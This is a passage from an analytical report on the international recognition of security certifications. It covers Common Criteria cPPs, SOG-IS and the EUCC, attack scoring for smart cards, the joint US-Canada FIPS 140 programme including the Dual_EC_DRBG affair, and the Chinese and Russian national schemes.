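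Governments can then publish statements endorsing a cPP, and some may make its use mandatory. The first four came out on 27 February 2015: one for firewalls, one for network devices and two for drive encryption. According to Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, laboratories could start using the supporting documents before the development board had finished reviewing them. The certification body in charge had to ensure that each evaluation complied with the general standard. If the board later found a fault in a supporting document, evaluators would use the general methodology for that part until the group had corrected it.

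As of August 2026, the management committee has endorsed eight groups. They cover application software, biometrics, database management systems, dedicated security components (hardware that stores keys and other secrets), full disk encryption, printers and copiers, network devices and firewalls, and USB storage. An endorsed group does not necessarily have a finished profile. The Application Software iTC published the first version of its *cPP APP SW* (2022) almost ten years after the vision statement and revised it in February 2024.

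The number of certificates that use a cPP is harder to determine, because Common Criteria's list of the groups doesn't include it. Slides from NIAP give 81 product evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year and 52 protection profiles. NIAP wrote some of those profiles for the American market, so 81 is only an upper limit on the number of cPP evaluations the United States completed that year.

### Slow drafting and missing profiles

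Some of the most detailed criticism came from atsec, which evaluates products commercially in the United States, Germany and Sweden and so had a stake in the demand for deep evaluations. In its *Response to Request for Information published in the Federal Register* (2010), the company had urged the US government to promote profiles that developers abroad would accept, so it was not against shared profiles.

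atsec's *Collaborative Protection Profiles and the Oracle of Delphi* (2012) doubted that the committee was ready to produce collaborative Protection Profiles (cPPs). It complained that the vision statement covered how to manage cPPs but gave the groups very little guidance on what to put in them. Almost a year after the Paris meeting, an atsec blogger (2013) did not know of a single published cPP. He had spent 18 months helping to write a profile for operating systems. The participants had agreed on the basic functions fairly easily, but only by leaving out other useful ones. This supports the worry that a profile written by many parties will contain only what none of them objects to.

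*Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions*, by Corsec, a consultancy that guides vendors through certification, reported that many schemes supported cPPs but warned against duplicating existing profiles.

The critics were right that drafting would be slow, as the first four cPPs came out 29 months after the vision statement. The transition period gave vendors some protection, although it ended only two and a half years after those first cPPs. The delay mattered more because the groups still don't cover most of the market. In 2011 Cisco proposed twelve communities as a start, including ones for operating systems, smart cards, wireless equipment and web applications. Of the eight groups that exist today, none is dedicated to operating systems, smart cards or wireless equipment.

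Governments can fill these gaps with their own profiles, as the United States has done. Article 2 still covers certificates based on such a profile as long as it requires no more than EAL2. But other governments have had no say in the requirements, and a vendor may still have to satisfy a different profile in each country.

*The Price to Pay* (2012), by atsec evaluator Rasma Mozuraite Araby, examined the consequences for government buyers. A buyer that wants an EAL4 evaluation of a product without a cPP can no longer share the cost of the deeper work with other members. If a cPP exists but the buyer needs higher assurance or an additional function, someone has to pay for the work outside the cPP. Araby expected vendors to repeat evaluations in several countries, even where those countries wanted the same things, and governments to pay higher prices as a result.

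The committee's partial answer was that members can make agreements with fewer partners, and that a vendor can have additional functions evaluated separately, with recognition up to EAL2. But the vendor then needs a second evaluation, and a government outside the smaller agreements gets no help with evaluations deeper than EAL2. Araby's objection therefore holds for buyers with unusual needs. For a ministry that wants an ordinary firewall, the cPP probably saves money, since the vendor can use one set of tests in every member country.

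She also quoted Yi Mao, who pointed out that a product might lack a cPP because it was innovative, through no fault of the vendor. This was a foreseeable result of the committee's policy of calling for cPPs only where several manufacturers offered similar products. A new type of product can be recognised only up to EAL2 until competitors appear and someone organises a group to write one.

Another worry was that work on profiles would draw effort away from the Common Criteria themselves. atsec (2012) noted that nobody in Paris had discussed how the standard should develop, and that its latest release contained only minor changes. The standard did eventually develop further when the 2022 edition added exact conformance, which suits the new profiles well.

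### Less analysis of the design

The most serious objection is that cPP evaluations are shallow. Article 2 allows activities from levels up to EAL4, but most cPPs seem to stay well below that limit. Keyfactor, a software company, tells its customers in *Common Criteria Evaluation* that most cPPs define no EAL and that the assurance package typically reads "EAL 1 ASE_SPD.1", which means EAL1 plus a description of the threats and assumptions the product has to deal with. At EAL1 the laboratory does not examine the product's internal design or source code.

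Corsec defended the American profiles, which take the same approach, in *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*. According to Corsec, vendors had been competing for higher EALs. Each step up gave the laboratory more documents to review and made the evaluation slower and more expensive, but did not make the product more secure. Corsec argued that a buyer could learn more from tests written for one type of product than from a lot of generic evidence.

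This is a good answer to anyone who treats an EAL as a measure of security, but a less convincing reason to skip the source code. Suppose a programmer left a hidden password in a firewall during development. An evaluator who follows the list of tests will see the firewall accept correct passwords and refuse wrong ones, and will probably never try the hidden one. An evaluator reading the code might find it. Two laboratories can both miss the flaw and report identical results, so their agreement doesn't show that the tests are good enough. Attackers have since exploited flaws in certified remote-access products from Ivanti.

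But the evaluator reading the code might also miss it. How much a code review finds depends on who does it and how long they spend, and a foreign government can't easily check either. In its 2010 response, atsec proposed continuous international supervision of the national schemes, which it thought would create enough trust in work done abroad. Supervision could improve poor laboratories, but it is less clear that it could make skilled reviewers in 18 countries find the same flaws. The CCRA's members chose not to depend on it for ordinary products.

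## Recognising high assurance within a small European group

The CCRA recognises only evaluation work that any member's laboratory can reproduce, which suits smart cards poorly. A thief can take a stolen bank card or passport to a laboratory, open the chip and spend months trying to extract its secret keys. Evaluators must attack the chip themselves to test whether it would resist, and their results depend on their skill and equipment. Under the 2010 agreement, SOG-IS members recognise such evaluations from one another, but only for certain types of hardware and only from certification bodies that have passed an extra test.

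According to the preamble to the SOG-IS text, even the most careful criteria cannot cover every eventuality, so evaluators and their supervisors will often have to rely on professional judgement. The CCRA's members dealt with this problem in 2014 by recognising less of the work that depends on judgement, whereas the SOG-IS members tried to make judgements in different countries similar enough to trust.

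### EAL4 for most products, EAL7 for some hardware

Eight countries took part from the start: Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Only government bodies from the EU or the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) can join. By 2019 there were 17 members, according to ENISA's *Transitioning Existing Certification Schemes to the Emerging EU Certification Framework* (2019).

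For IT products in general, the members recognise certificates up to EAL4. Germany should therefore have recognised the whole 2018 evaluation of the Swedish company's EAL4 server operating system, while Japan, under the CCRA, only had to recognise the parts up to EAL2. If the company had paid for an EAL5 evaluation, Germany would still have had to recognise the certificate only up to EAL4, and the Swedish certification body would have had to print "for components up to EAL 4" next to the agreement's mark.

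Recognition above EAL4 exists only in technical domains. SOG-IS defines a domain as a family of products whose evaluation requires the same technical skills, especially for vulnerability analysis. For example, evaluators need similar skills and equipment to attack a bank card and a driver's tachograph card, although the two cards have different buyers.

The first domain, smart cards and similar devices, covers products whose security depends largely on the chip. It includes passport chips and trusted platform modules, which store keys inside a computer. The 2010 text gives two main reasons for treating them separately from ordinary computers: attackers can often get hold of the device, and it has to protect its keys without outside help. The second domain, hardware devices with security boxes, covers products that rely on a tamper-resistant enclosure, such as payment terminals, smart meters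 and the hardware security modules in which banks keep their keys. According to BSI, the members were still setting up this second domain in about 2014.

In both domains, recognition can extend to EAL7. ANSSI's *International Agreements* reports that the French certification body has this status for both. The 1999 agreement had not limited such recognition to certain products, so a German operating system certified at EAL5 under it counted in full in France. If its evaluation began after April 2010, France only had to recognise the parts up to EAL4. The Europeans therefore narrowed recognition four years before the CCRA did, though by much less.

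### How a certification body qualifies for a domain

Under Annex G.5 of the agreement, a certification body can apply for a technical domain only after it has had ordinary recognition at EAL4 for more than a year and has issued at least three certificates that the other members recognise. It applies through its government, naming the domain and the assurance levels it wants.

The next step is shadow certification, in which experts from at least two other members follow the applicant's work on evaluations in that domain at the higher assurance levels. The management committee can also send experts to the applicant's laboratories to inspect the premises and question the staff. Finally, it can choose products and have the applicant analyse them for vulnerabilities, using the group's agreed attack methods. This last test is probably the hardest to prepare for, because the applicant cannot pick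 a product that it knows well or that is easy to evaluate.

The experts normally come from countries that have already qualified in the same domain. They report to the committee, which can accept the applicant, reject it, or accept it at a lower level than it requested. Acceptance requires a unanimous vote, and one abstention blocks it. The CCRA's entry test is lighter, since experts watch the applicant handle ordinary evaluations but do not separately test whether its laboratories can break into a chip.

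Spain's case suggests that qualifying can take years. Its certification body was already a candidate for the smart-card domain when the agreement took effect in April 2010, but BSI recognises its certificates in that domain only from May 2013. ANSSI lists five bodies that have qualified for smart cards, from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The British body stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Most of the 17 members therefore relied on a few countries for high-assurance evaluations.

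The test also has weaknesses. The laboratory visits and the vulnerability analysis are optional for the committee, so an applicant might qualify without either. Periodic assessments after admission need the government's consent, as under the CCRA, though in such a small group a refusal would presumably make the others suspicious. A body that fails has up to six months to correct the problems before it can lose its status permanently.

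### Giving an attack a score

The members also had to agree on what counts as a pass. ENISA notes that the international handbook for evaluators, the Common Evaluation Methodology, does not cover design, testing and vulnerability analysis at the highest assurance levels. Without further guidance, each national scheme would have had to fill the gap in its own way, and an EAL6 card in France might have been tested against easier attacks than one in Germany.

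A working group of the members therefore wrote common supporting documents, which the members committed to accept. One is a catalogue of attack methods that a qualified certification body must know and be able to apply. The members keep part of this material confidential because criminals could also use it to break into bank cards. Another document sets out how evaluators rate an attack, which they do by giving it points for each of the five factors in attack potential and adding them up.

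This example uses invented scores. Suppose evaluators have extracted a key from an identity card. An attack is rated Moderate at 20 to 24 points, High at 25 to 29, and Beyond High at 30 or more.

| Factor | What the attack took | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months | 5 |
| Expertise | One expert | 5 |
| Knowledge of the product | Confidential design documents | 6 |
| Access to the product | Several dozen cards | 4 |
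| Equipment | Specialised, but on sale | 7 |
| Total | | 27 |

The attack scores 27, which is High. The card fails at AVA_VAN.5, where it has to resist attackers with High potential. It would pass at AVA_VAN.4, where it only has to resist attackers with Moderate potential, and the weakness would count as a residual vulnerability.

Suppose a laboratory in another country carries out the same attack but classes the equipment as custom-built and gives it 10 points. The total rises to 30, which makes the attack Beyond High, so the card passes at AVA_VAN.5. Both laboratories were competent and found the same weakness, but they reached opposite verdicts because they classified one machine differently. A common document can settle in advance how to classify equipment, and the members can update it when a machine becomes cheaper or easier to buy.

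Some judgement remains, for instance about whether a faster team would have needed two months. A common catalogue also cannot help with an attack that nobody in the group has thought of, and may make it more likely that all the laboratories overlook the same one. In 2024, researchers disclosed EUCLEAK, a serious weakness in certified security chips.

### Why the group held together

The best argument for recognition at this level of assurance is how companies make smart cards. Suppose a Spanish ministry orders identity cards that use a German company's chip and a French company's operating system. The German certification body has already certified the chip at EAL6. A French laboratory now has to evaluate the complete card, whose security depends on the chip.

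If France recognised the German certificate only up to EAL2, it would know only that the chip resists Basic attackers. For the card to be certified at a high level, the French laboratory would have to attack the chip again, using design documents that the German company might not want to hand over. Because France recognises the whole evaluation, the laboratory can build on the German results and concentrate on the operating system and how it uses the chip. One of the group's binding documents covers such composite evaluations. The EU scheme that replaced the national ones also requires the first laboratory to share the relevant information with the second.

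Without deep recognition, evaluators would have to repeat the most expensive part of their work for every new card that used the chip. A firewall maker also saves money when a foreign government accepts its certificate, but evaluating a firewall doesn't usually depend on another country's certificate.

It also helped that only four certification bodies had qualified for smart cards when the agreement started, and that their experts could meet in one working group. They dealt with a single industry, whose companies presumably wanted one demanding evaluation valid throughout Europe. The laboratories specialised in this work and had to invest in costly equipment, which gave them and their governments a reason to keep the group going.

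EU law also created demand for certification. ENISA lists protection profiles for passports, electronic signature devices and tachograph cards among those that EU rules make mandatory. A maker of signature devices therefore couldn't skip certification, even if it found the process too slow or expensive. The United Kingdom gave weak demand from buyers as one reason it stopped issuing certificates. A scheme for passport chips is much less likely to face that problem.

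These conditions make it difficult to say how much the agreement itself contributed to the group's survival. A strict entry test and a common points table probably helped. But the members never managed to extend the model beyond specialised hardware, and their only new domain after 2010 was for security boxes. A domain for operating systems would need evaluators in several countries to agree on the relevant attacks and keep up with software that changes far more often than a chip.

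### Fixed-time evaluations in France and Germany

France and Germany have a separate agreement to recognise each other's certificates from fixed-time evaluations, which do not use the Common Criteria. The French scheme is called CSPN and the German one BSZ. The laboratory gets a set amount of time to try to break the product and check its main security claims. The vendor has far fewer documents to write than under the Common Criteria and knows roughly what the evaluation will cost.

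By the CCRA's reasoning, fixed-time evaluation is a poor candidate for recognition, because the result depends heavily on where the evaluators decide to look in the few weeks available, and a second laboratory might look somewhere else. The two agencies can accept this more easily than 36 governments could, because they have worked together for decades and know each other's laboratories. A mistake also matters less, since a fixed-time certificate provides much less assurance than an EAL6 one. A small group can therefore be useful for quick evaluations as well as very deep ones, though an agreement between two experienced agencies is weak evidence that a larger group could do the same.

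### The EU replaces the national schemes

The SOG-IS agreement was not legally binding and never covered the whole EU. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 allowed the EU to set up certification schemes whose certificates are valid in every member state. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the rules for the first such scheme, the EUCC.

The regulation entered into force on 27 February 2024 and has applied in full since 27 February 2025. The national Common Criteria schemes it replaced stopped having effect on that second date, except that they had another year to finish evaluations already under way. In April 2025, Security Informed (2025) reported that ANSSI had issued the first EUCC certificates after evaluations by the French laboratory SERMA. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, the national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates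 since the start of March 2026.

The EUCC has two levels, set by the strength of attacker a product must resist rather than by its EAL. "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and 2, and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to 5. The scheme keeps the two technical domains, and products outside them can normally reach only AVA_VAN.3. A product can exceed this limit if it follows a protection profile that the Commission has listed for the higher levels, or if the national authority approves an evaluation method for an exceptional case. After the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) updated the lists in December 2025, they contained only two such profiles, both for equipment that creates electronic signatures remotely.

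The EUCC is stricter than the SOG-IS agreement in one respect. Under the SOG-IS agreement, the German body could certify an operating system at EAL6, and the other members would recognise the certificate up to EAL4. EAL6 includes AVA_VAN.5, so the German body can't issue that certificate under the EUCC without an exception.

The group's methods for rating attacks are now part of EU law. The December 2025 update made new versions of the rating documents binding in both domains, but only for certifications that start after the change. Two cards with AVA_VAN.5 certificates from 2026 may therefore have been evaluated under different versions of the rules. The catalogue of attack methods is not on the list of binding documents, perhaps because ENISA has to publish every document on that list.

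The EUCC also ended the state monopoly on certification. The 2010 agreement, like the CCRA, accepted only one certification body per country and excluded purely commercial ones. An accredited private company can now certify products, though it needs further authorisation for the level "high". *Our First EUCC Certificate* reports that the certification body of atsec, an evaluation company, certified a file-erasing program at EAL2, which corresponds to "substantial". atsec also runs evaluation laboratories, two of which its certification body has approved. EU rules require testing and certification to be independent of each other, but atsec's arrangement is close to the one that worried the CCRA's committee in 2006.

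Any certification body that issues certificates at the level "high" must undergo peer assessment at least every five years, normally on site. In the technical domains, the assessors also visit the laboratories and interview evaluators about specific attacks. Their report goes to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, where the national authorities sit. The group can publish a negative opinion if the certification body does not correct its faults in time. A government can no longer stop an assessment by withdrawing its consent.

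This system still has gaps. Bodies that issue only "substantial" certificates are exempt from peer assessment. Under the article on assessment reports, the only penalty for a negative opinion is its publication, so it is mainly up to the home country's authority to act against a weak body. National practice also still differs, even though these countries share a law, a court and a market. European Accreditation's *Workshop on Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, a notice for a meeting in April 2026, mentions several unresolved issues in how national bodies accredit EUCC laboratories.

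### What happens to certificates from outside the EU

A country outside the EU that wants its certificates recognised under the EUCC must conclude an agreement with the Union as a whole. The European Commission's conditions go well beyond the CCRA's. The country needs an independent public authority that can investigate certification bodies and impose penalties, an independent accreditation body, and procedures for handling vulnerabilities and complaints. For certificates at the "high" level, it must also accept a joint mechanism equivalent to the EU's peer assessment.

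These agreements are meant to replace existing ones, which seem to include the CCRA for EU states. In the meantime, the regulation's recitals let member states continue their existing arrangements with other countries "for a limited period". The European Commission did not say when that period ends. As of October 2026, an EU government can therefore still accept a Japanese EAL2 certificate under the CCRA, but the vendor can't be sure how long this will last.

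EU states do not seem in a hurry to leave the CCRA. Seven of its 18 issuing members belong to the EU. According to its Digital Security Authority, Cyprus joined in July 2025, five months after the EUCC began to apply.

Recognition in the other direction is also uncertain. A French smart card with an EUCC certificate at AVA_VAN.5 is recognised throughout the EU, but the CCRA does not require Japan to recognise more than the parts up to EAL2. The certificate that atsec issued is within that limit, since its evaluation was only at EAL2, but the CCRA's 2006 decision excludes purely commercial certification bodies. Under that decision, Japan would not have to recognise the certificate, even though every EU state treats it as valid.

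Norway and the United Kingdom were founding members of the 2010 agreement and are outside the EU. Norway still issues certificates. The EUCC regulation is marked as relevant to the European Economic Area, so Norway can come under it if the EEA's joint committee adds the regulation to the EEA agreement. Otherwise, once the transitional period ends, Norway would need an agreement with the Union, as Japan would. The United Kingdom no longer belongs to either of the groups from which SOG-IS members must come, but this affects it less than it would Norway because it has stopped issuing certificates. It can still accept European ones.

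## Running one programme jointly: the United States, Canada and FIPS 140

The United States and Canada avoid most of these difficulties for encryption products by jointly running the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). A vendor that wants to sell encryption to either government applies to the CMVP and gets one certificate that counts in both countries.

A cryptographic module is the part of a system that encrypts data, makes digital signatures and manages keys. It can be a chip, a circuit board or a software library. Because the Common Criteria do not cover the strength of encryption algorithms, the United States and Canada use FIPS 140 for these modules, a US federal standard that allows only NIST-approved algorithms.

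According to Snouffer's *FIPS 140-2 The Next Generation (The Cryptographic Module Validation Program)*, NIST established the programme on 17 July 1995 as a joint effort with Canada. The first Common Criteria arrangement came three years later. The Canadian partner was the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the country's signals intelligence agency. CSE's public-facing branch, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, now does the work and describes itself in *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* as joint manager and Canadian certification authority.

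The partnership is not quite equal. NIST publishes the standard and collects the fees, and its own accreditation programme, NVLAP, accredits the laboratories.

Those laboratories can be outside North America. NVLAP has accredited some in Germany, Spain and Japan, among other places, and the Japanese company ECSEC advertises the service to vendors there in *CMVP Testing*. For this work, a laboratory in Tokyo answers to the CMVP, not to a Japanese certification body. The programme can therefore use foreign laboratories without having to trust foreign governments to supervise them.

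### What the laboratory tests

Suppose the Swedish company wants to sell its firewall to a US agency. The firewall encrypts the connection that administrators use to manage it, and the agency requires a validated module for that encryption. The company can have its own module tested or use one that is already validated, such as the module from OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library.

Either way, the vendor of the module first draws a boundary around it, and the laboratory examines only what is inside, not the rest of the firewall. As Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University explains in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), the certificate covers the module and not the application around it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security goes further, telling buyers that a validated product ensures "the vendor implemented the product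 correctly". That overstates what the validation covers if the product is a firewall and the module is one library inside it.

FIPS 140 has four security levels. They mainly grade how well a module protects itself, whereas an EAL grades how deeply evaluators examined a product. Level 1 requires no physical protection beyond production-grade parts, so software can meet it. At Level 2, tampering with hardware must leave signs, such as a broken seal. A Level 3 device must resist intrusion and erase its keys if somebody opens the cover. Level 4 adds physical protection against advanced attacks, according to Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*.

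In the algorithm tests, NIST supplies inputs for which it already knows the correct outputs, and the module's outputs must match them. For example, AES, the standard encryption algorithm, has only one correct output for a particular key and message. A large module needs many of these tests. For one version of the module for Go, Google's programming language, the results fill 3,366 rows, one for each combination of algorithm and computer, as the module's maintainer reported in Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026).

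The laboratory cannot check random numbers against answers known in advance, so it collects raw samples from the module's source of randomness and assesses how unpredictable they are. For the same version of the Go module, the laboratory asked for another 300 million samples, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025).

### From laboratory report to joint certificate

The steps below follow NIST's *Modules In Process*, with the preparations that Geomys described.

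1. The vendor obtains certificates for its algorithms and, if the module has its own source of randomness, for that too. It also writes a security policy, a public document on what the module does and how to run it in its approved mode.
2. The laboratory tests the module against the remaining requirements. It sends the CMVP its documents and a signed letter recommending validation.
3. NIST collects its fee. CMVP staff check the package for obvious problems and return it to the laboratory if they find any.
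4. The report waits until reviewers are free. They read it and send the laboratory one combined set of comments.
5. The laboratory answers, and may have to test or document more. This can go back and forth several times.
6. After a last check by both sides, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and posts the module on its website.

The programme also issues a consolidated certificate for each month. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) for November was signed by Lyall King on 18 December and Andrew Regenscheid on 23 January, presumably each for one of the two governments. Some of the modules had been on the public list since 12 November, so the decision that matters to buyers evidently comes earlier, when the CMVP posts the module.

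It is less clear how much of the review each country does. According to an older NIST page, the documents went to both NIST and the Canadian centre. The current description mentions only "the CMVP" and its reviewers. If a NIST employee reviews a report alone, Canada relies on American work it did not see, as it would under a recognition agreement. However, Canada does belong to the body that sets the reviewers' rules.

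### Why the partners need little trust in each other

In the smart-card example, two competent laboratories reached opposite verdicts because they classified the same machine differently. Laboratories can't disagree in that way about whether an AES output is correct. A cryptographic module is small, the vendor has to define its boundary, and much of the testing consists of comparing numbers. Recognition agreements would be much easier to write if all evaluations were like this.

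A joint programme also removes the differences between national schemes that worry CCRA members. The same guidance applies to every laboratory, wherever it is. If reviewers find that laboratories interpret a requirement in two ways, they can set one interpretation for all of them without needing 18 certification bodies to agree. A vendor can still look for a lenient laboratory, but the same programme reviews every laboratory's reports. Canada doesn't need to peer-assess an American scheme, because Canadian officials help run the joint programme.

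This argument works well for encryption algorithms but less well for the rest of FIPS 140, where someone has to judge, for example, whether a casing would resist a skilled intruder. Even the tests of randomness leave room for doubt. NIST sent back the Go module's application for its randomness certificate because the laboratory had not collected data that a new procedure might require. Geomys complained that the procedure did not appear to be public, so the company had to rely on the laboratory's guidance.

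### One queue for everyone

A company unhappy with the CMVP has to wait because it can't take its product to another body, as it could under the Common Criteria by moving from the German certification body to the Dutch one.

By 2024 the wait was so long that the programme began to offer interim certificates. These lasted two years instead of five and rested on a less rigorous review, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. Under the rules in Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, which applied to reports submitted before 1 January 2024, reviewers dealt first with vendors that had chosen an interim certificate. Vendors that had already chosen one had until 1 December 2024 to submit their reports, and by then no others could opt for one. Buyers in both Canada and the United States got the weaker certificates.

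Waiting times have since fallen. Masaryk University's sec-certs project saves daily copies of the official queue, and its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the Go module gives dates for two successive versions.

| Stage | First version, from May 2025 | Second version, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 200 days | 78 days |
| Laboratory correcting the package | none | 2 days |
| Review | 116 days | 29 days |
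| Laboratory answering comments | 15 days | 34 days |
| CMVP considering the answers | 13 days | 55 days |
| Total | 344 days | 198 days |

Reviewers presumably found the second version easier because they had just read the first. But other modules also wait less before a review begins. An Intel module that joined the queue in June 2025 waited 250 days, according to its sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. In NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026, nine of the 13 modules waiting for a reviewer had been there for less than five weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting for about a year or more, one of them since August 2025. A module cannot move on until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee, so unpaid fees may explain the four long waits.

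The list had 181 entries on that date, 172 of them with details. Of those, 101 were with the CMVP, 65 were with laboratories, and six were at the billing or final stage. Hiring more reviewers would therefore help with only part of the queue.

These figures leave out the work before a module joins the list. The laboratory cannot submit a module until the certificate for randomness arrives, and that certificate has its own queue, which Geomys put at up to three months. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counts from the software's release instead. OpenSSL released version 3.5 in April 2025 and received the certificate for its module in November 2026, about 19 months later. That version introduced ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST had standardised to resist future quantum computers. Of the 854 module records under the current standard that Hurst examined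 in December 2026, only 23 covered either algorithm. Governments that wanted to switch to the new algorithms had to wait for their own programme to certify modules that included them.

NIST is trying to automate some of the work (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026). The algorithm tests are well suited to automation because a computer can compare the answers.

### The retirement of FIPS 140-2

The programme has also had to move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3. It began validating modules under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020, had stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2 by 2022, and planned to retire all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates on 21 September 2026.

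Many replacements were not ready two months before that date. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, counted 614 modules with full certification under the new standard, 285 under review and another 234 in laboratories. The number under review had fallen to 196 by 22 August, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*.

The retirement appears to have gone ahead on schedule. Ivezic published guidance in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (2026) on the day it was due, and Hurst's December survey considered only FIPS 140-3 modules. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a website the agency still updates, gave a figure of more than 1,000 active modules in November 2026. Hurst found fewer under the new standard, so NIST's figure probably dates from before the retirement. Several hundred modules may have lost their active status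 at once.

The programme moved these modules to a "historical" list, but they remained usable. NIST advises agencies not to put them into new systems but lets agencies buy more for existing systems. Only a "revoked" certificate stops counting altogether.

US agencies have applied this advice in different ways. Because the certificate is shared, the two governments need not argue about who tested a module, but each agency still decides how far to rely on an old certificate. FedRAMP told cloud companies to choose between an old module and an uncertified new one, record the choice as a risk and manage it themselves. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission was stricter about voting machines. Its *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) lets manufacturers that apply before 1 January 2027 ask the agency to accept a historical module case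 by case, with a written justification. After that date, the agency will accept only active modules.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

The worst known failure around FIPS 140 began in the standards in 2006, when NIST approved four methods for generating random numbers, any of which modules could use. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which was slower than the others and relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, with no public explanation of where Q had come from.

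The generator keeps a secret number, s. In each round it multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the result's x-coordinate, then multiplies P by s and uses the x-coordinate of that result as the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can recover the point sQ from one output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, whose x-coordinate is the next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys. Working out d from P and Q is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have known it from the start.

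Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. NIST kept the method on its approved list for another six years, and validated modules contained it, as 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) notes. The security company RSA made it the default in a widely sold library. Vendors worried about the points could not replace them in modules seeking FIPS 140 validation, because the NIST standard required the published ones.

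In September 2013 the New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written the standard and appeared to have engineered the weakness. NIST said it would not deliberately weaken a standard, but it advised against using the method that month and withdrew it in 2014. An outside committee later urged NIST to rely less on the NSA's expertise. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knew d, so the back door remains a strong suspicion.

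Canada's documented role was in the international version of the standard, which ISO published. According to the same newspaper, CSE ran the drafting, and an NSA memo described quiet talks with CSE and the head of the Canadian delegation before the NSA submitted its own rewrite and became sole editor. This makes it hard to regard Canada as an independent check, though it doesn't prove that CSE knew of a back door. Canada's independence is especially doubtful because it was a full partner in the programme, which went on certifying modules that contained the method.

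The laboratories could hardly have caught the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG, because a module that calculated the algorithm exactly as NIST specified gave the right answers and passed. atsec's *Commercial Assurance of Cryptography in North America* states that validating an algorithm shows that the vendor implemented it correctly, not that the algorithm is sound. A second government repeating the same tests would have got the same results.

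The narrow, objective tests that make a joint programme easy to run also leave its members dependent on whoever writes the standard. Canada can partly protect itself by advising its own departments on which approved algorithms to use. A partner that wanted more protection would need its own cryptographers, which CSE had, as well as a real say in the standard and the willingness to refuse a method that its larger partner wanted.

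### Other governments

No agreement like the CCRA obliges a third country to accept FIPS 140 certificates, though any government or company can ask for one. ECSEC calls FIPS 140-3 the de facto standard for cryptographic modules. It has an interest in saying so, but the official queue partly supports the claim. In November 2026 the queue included products from South Korean, Japanese, French, German and Swiss companies, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Hikvision, though China has strict cryptography rules of its own.

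Japan and South Korea run separate programmes. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency tests modules against ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard from which FIPS 140-3 now takes its requirements. The Japanese and North American programmes therefore use much the same text, but each government keeps its own list of approved algorithms. In South Korea, the National Intelligence Service oversees validation for government use, and the programme is built around Korean algorithms such as ARIA and SEED. Samsung had eight entries in the North American queue on 30 November, but to sell the same encryption to its own government it has to go through the Korean programme as well.

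## Certifying at home and accepting no foreign certificate: China and Russia

China and Russia don't recognise foreign certificates for encryption modules or for products such as firewalls. Japan and South Korea also insist on testing encryption modules themselves, but as CCRA members they recognise foreign certificates for products such as firewalls. The Swedish company can't sell its firewall in China until a Chinese institution has tested or certified it. In Russia, even without sanctions, an agency that has to use certified products could not accept the company's existing certificate. The company has to start again in each country, under local rules and with a laboratory that the local government has approved.

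### Why a state might trust only its own laboratories

Russian officials have long worried about "undeclared capabilities", meaning functions that a product's documentation doesn't mention. For example, a firewall could pass every filtering test and still open a connection for anyone who sends it a particular series of packets. The State Technical Commission's 1999 guidance document, *Защита от несанкционированного доступа к информации*, graded security software, both Russian and imported, by how thoroughly evaluators had checked it for such functions.

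A foreign certificate also depends on a foreign government. If Russia recognised American and Canadian certificates, it would be relying on the NSA and its Canadian counterpart to judge the security of its products, though both agencies presumably want to get into its networks. Russia has some reason to fear that they would approve a product they could break into, because validated modules for years contained Dual_EC_DRBG, a method with a suspected back door.

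Even if every foreign evaluator were honest, such a state would learn little about hidden functions from a foreign certificate, because evaluators don't read the source code at EAL2, the CCRA's usual limit. A government looking for back doors would still have to do a deeper evaluation itself.

National control has limits too. A Russian reviewer could miss a back door that looks like an ordinary programming mistake as easily as a German reviewer could. A national scheme is also unlikely to protect users from a back door their own government wants.

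### China's rules for products

China has had its own version of the Common Criteria, GB/T 18336, since 2001. A standards seller lists the second part of the 2015 edition, *GB/T 18336.2-2015* (2015), with both a Chinese and an ISO/IEC number. The current edition has five parts, like the 2022 international edition. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that China's standards committee adopted it in April 2024 and that it took effect that November. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body, evaluates products against the standard and grades them by EAL.

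A firewall sold in China has to meet a mandatory standard, however, and an EAL certificate does not satisfy that requirement. Mandatory standards have numbers beginning with "GB" alone, while the "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, as the record for *GB/T 18336.5-2024* (2024) confirms.

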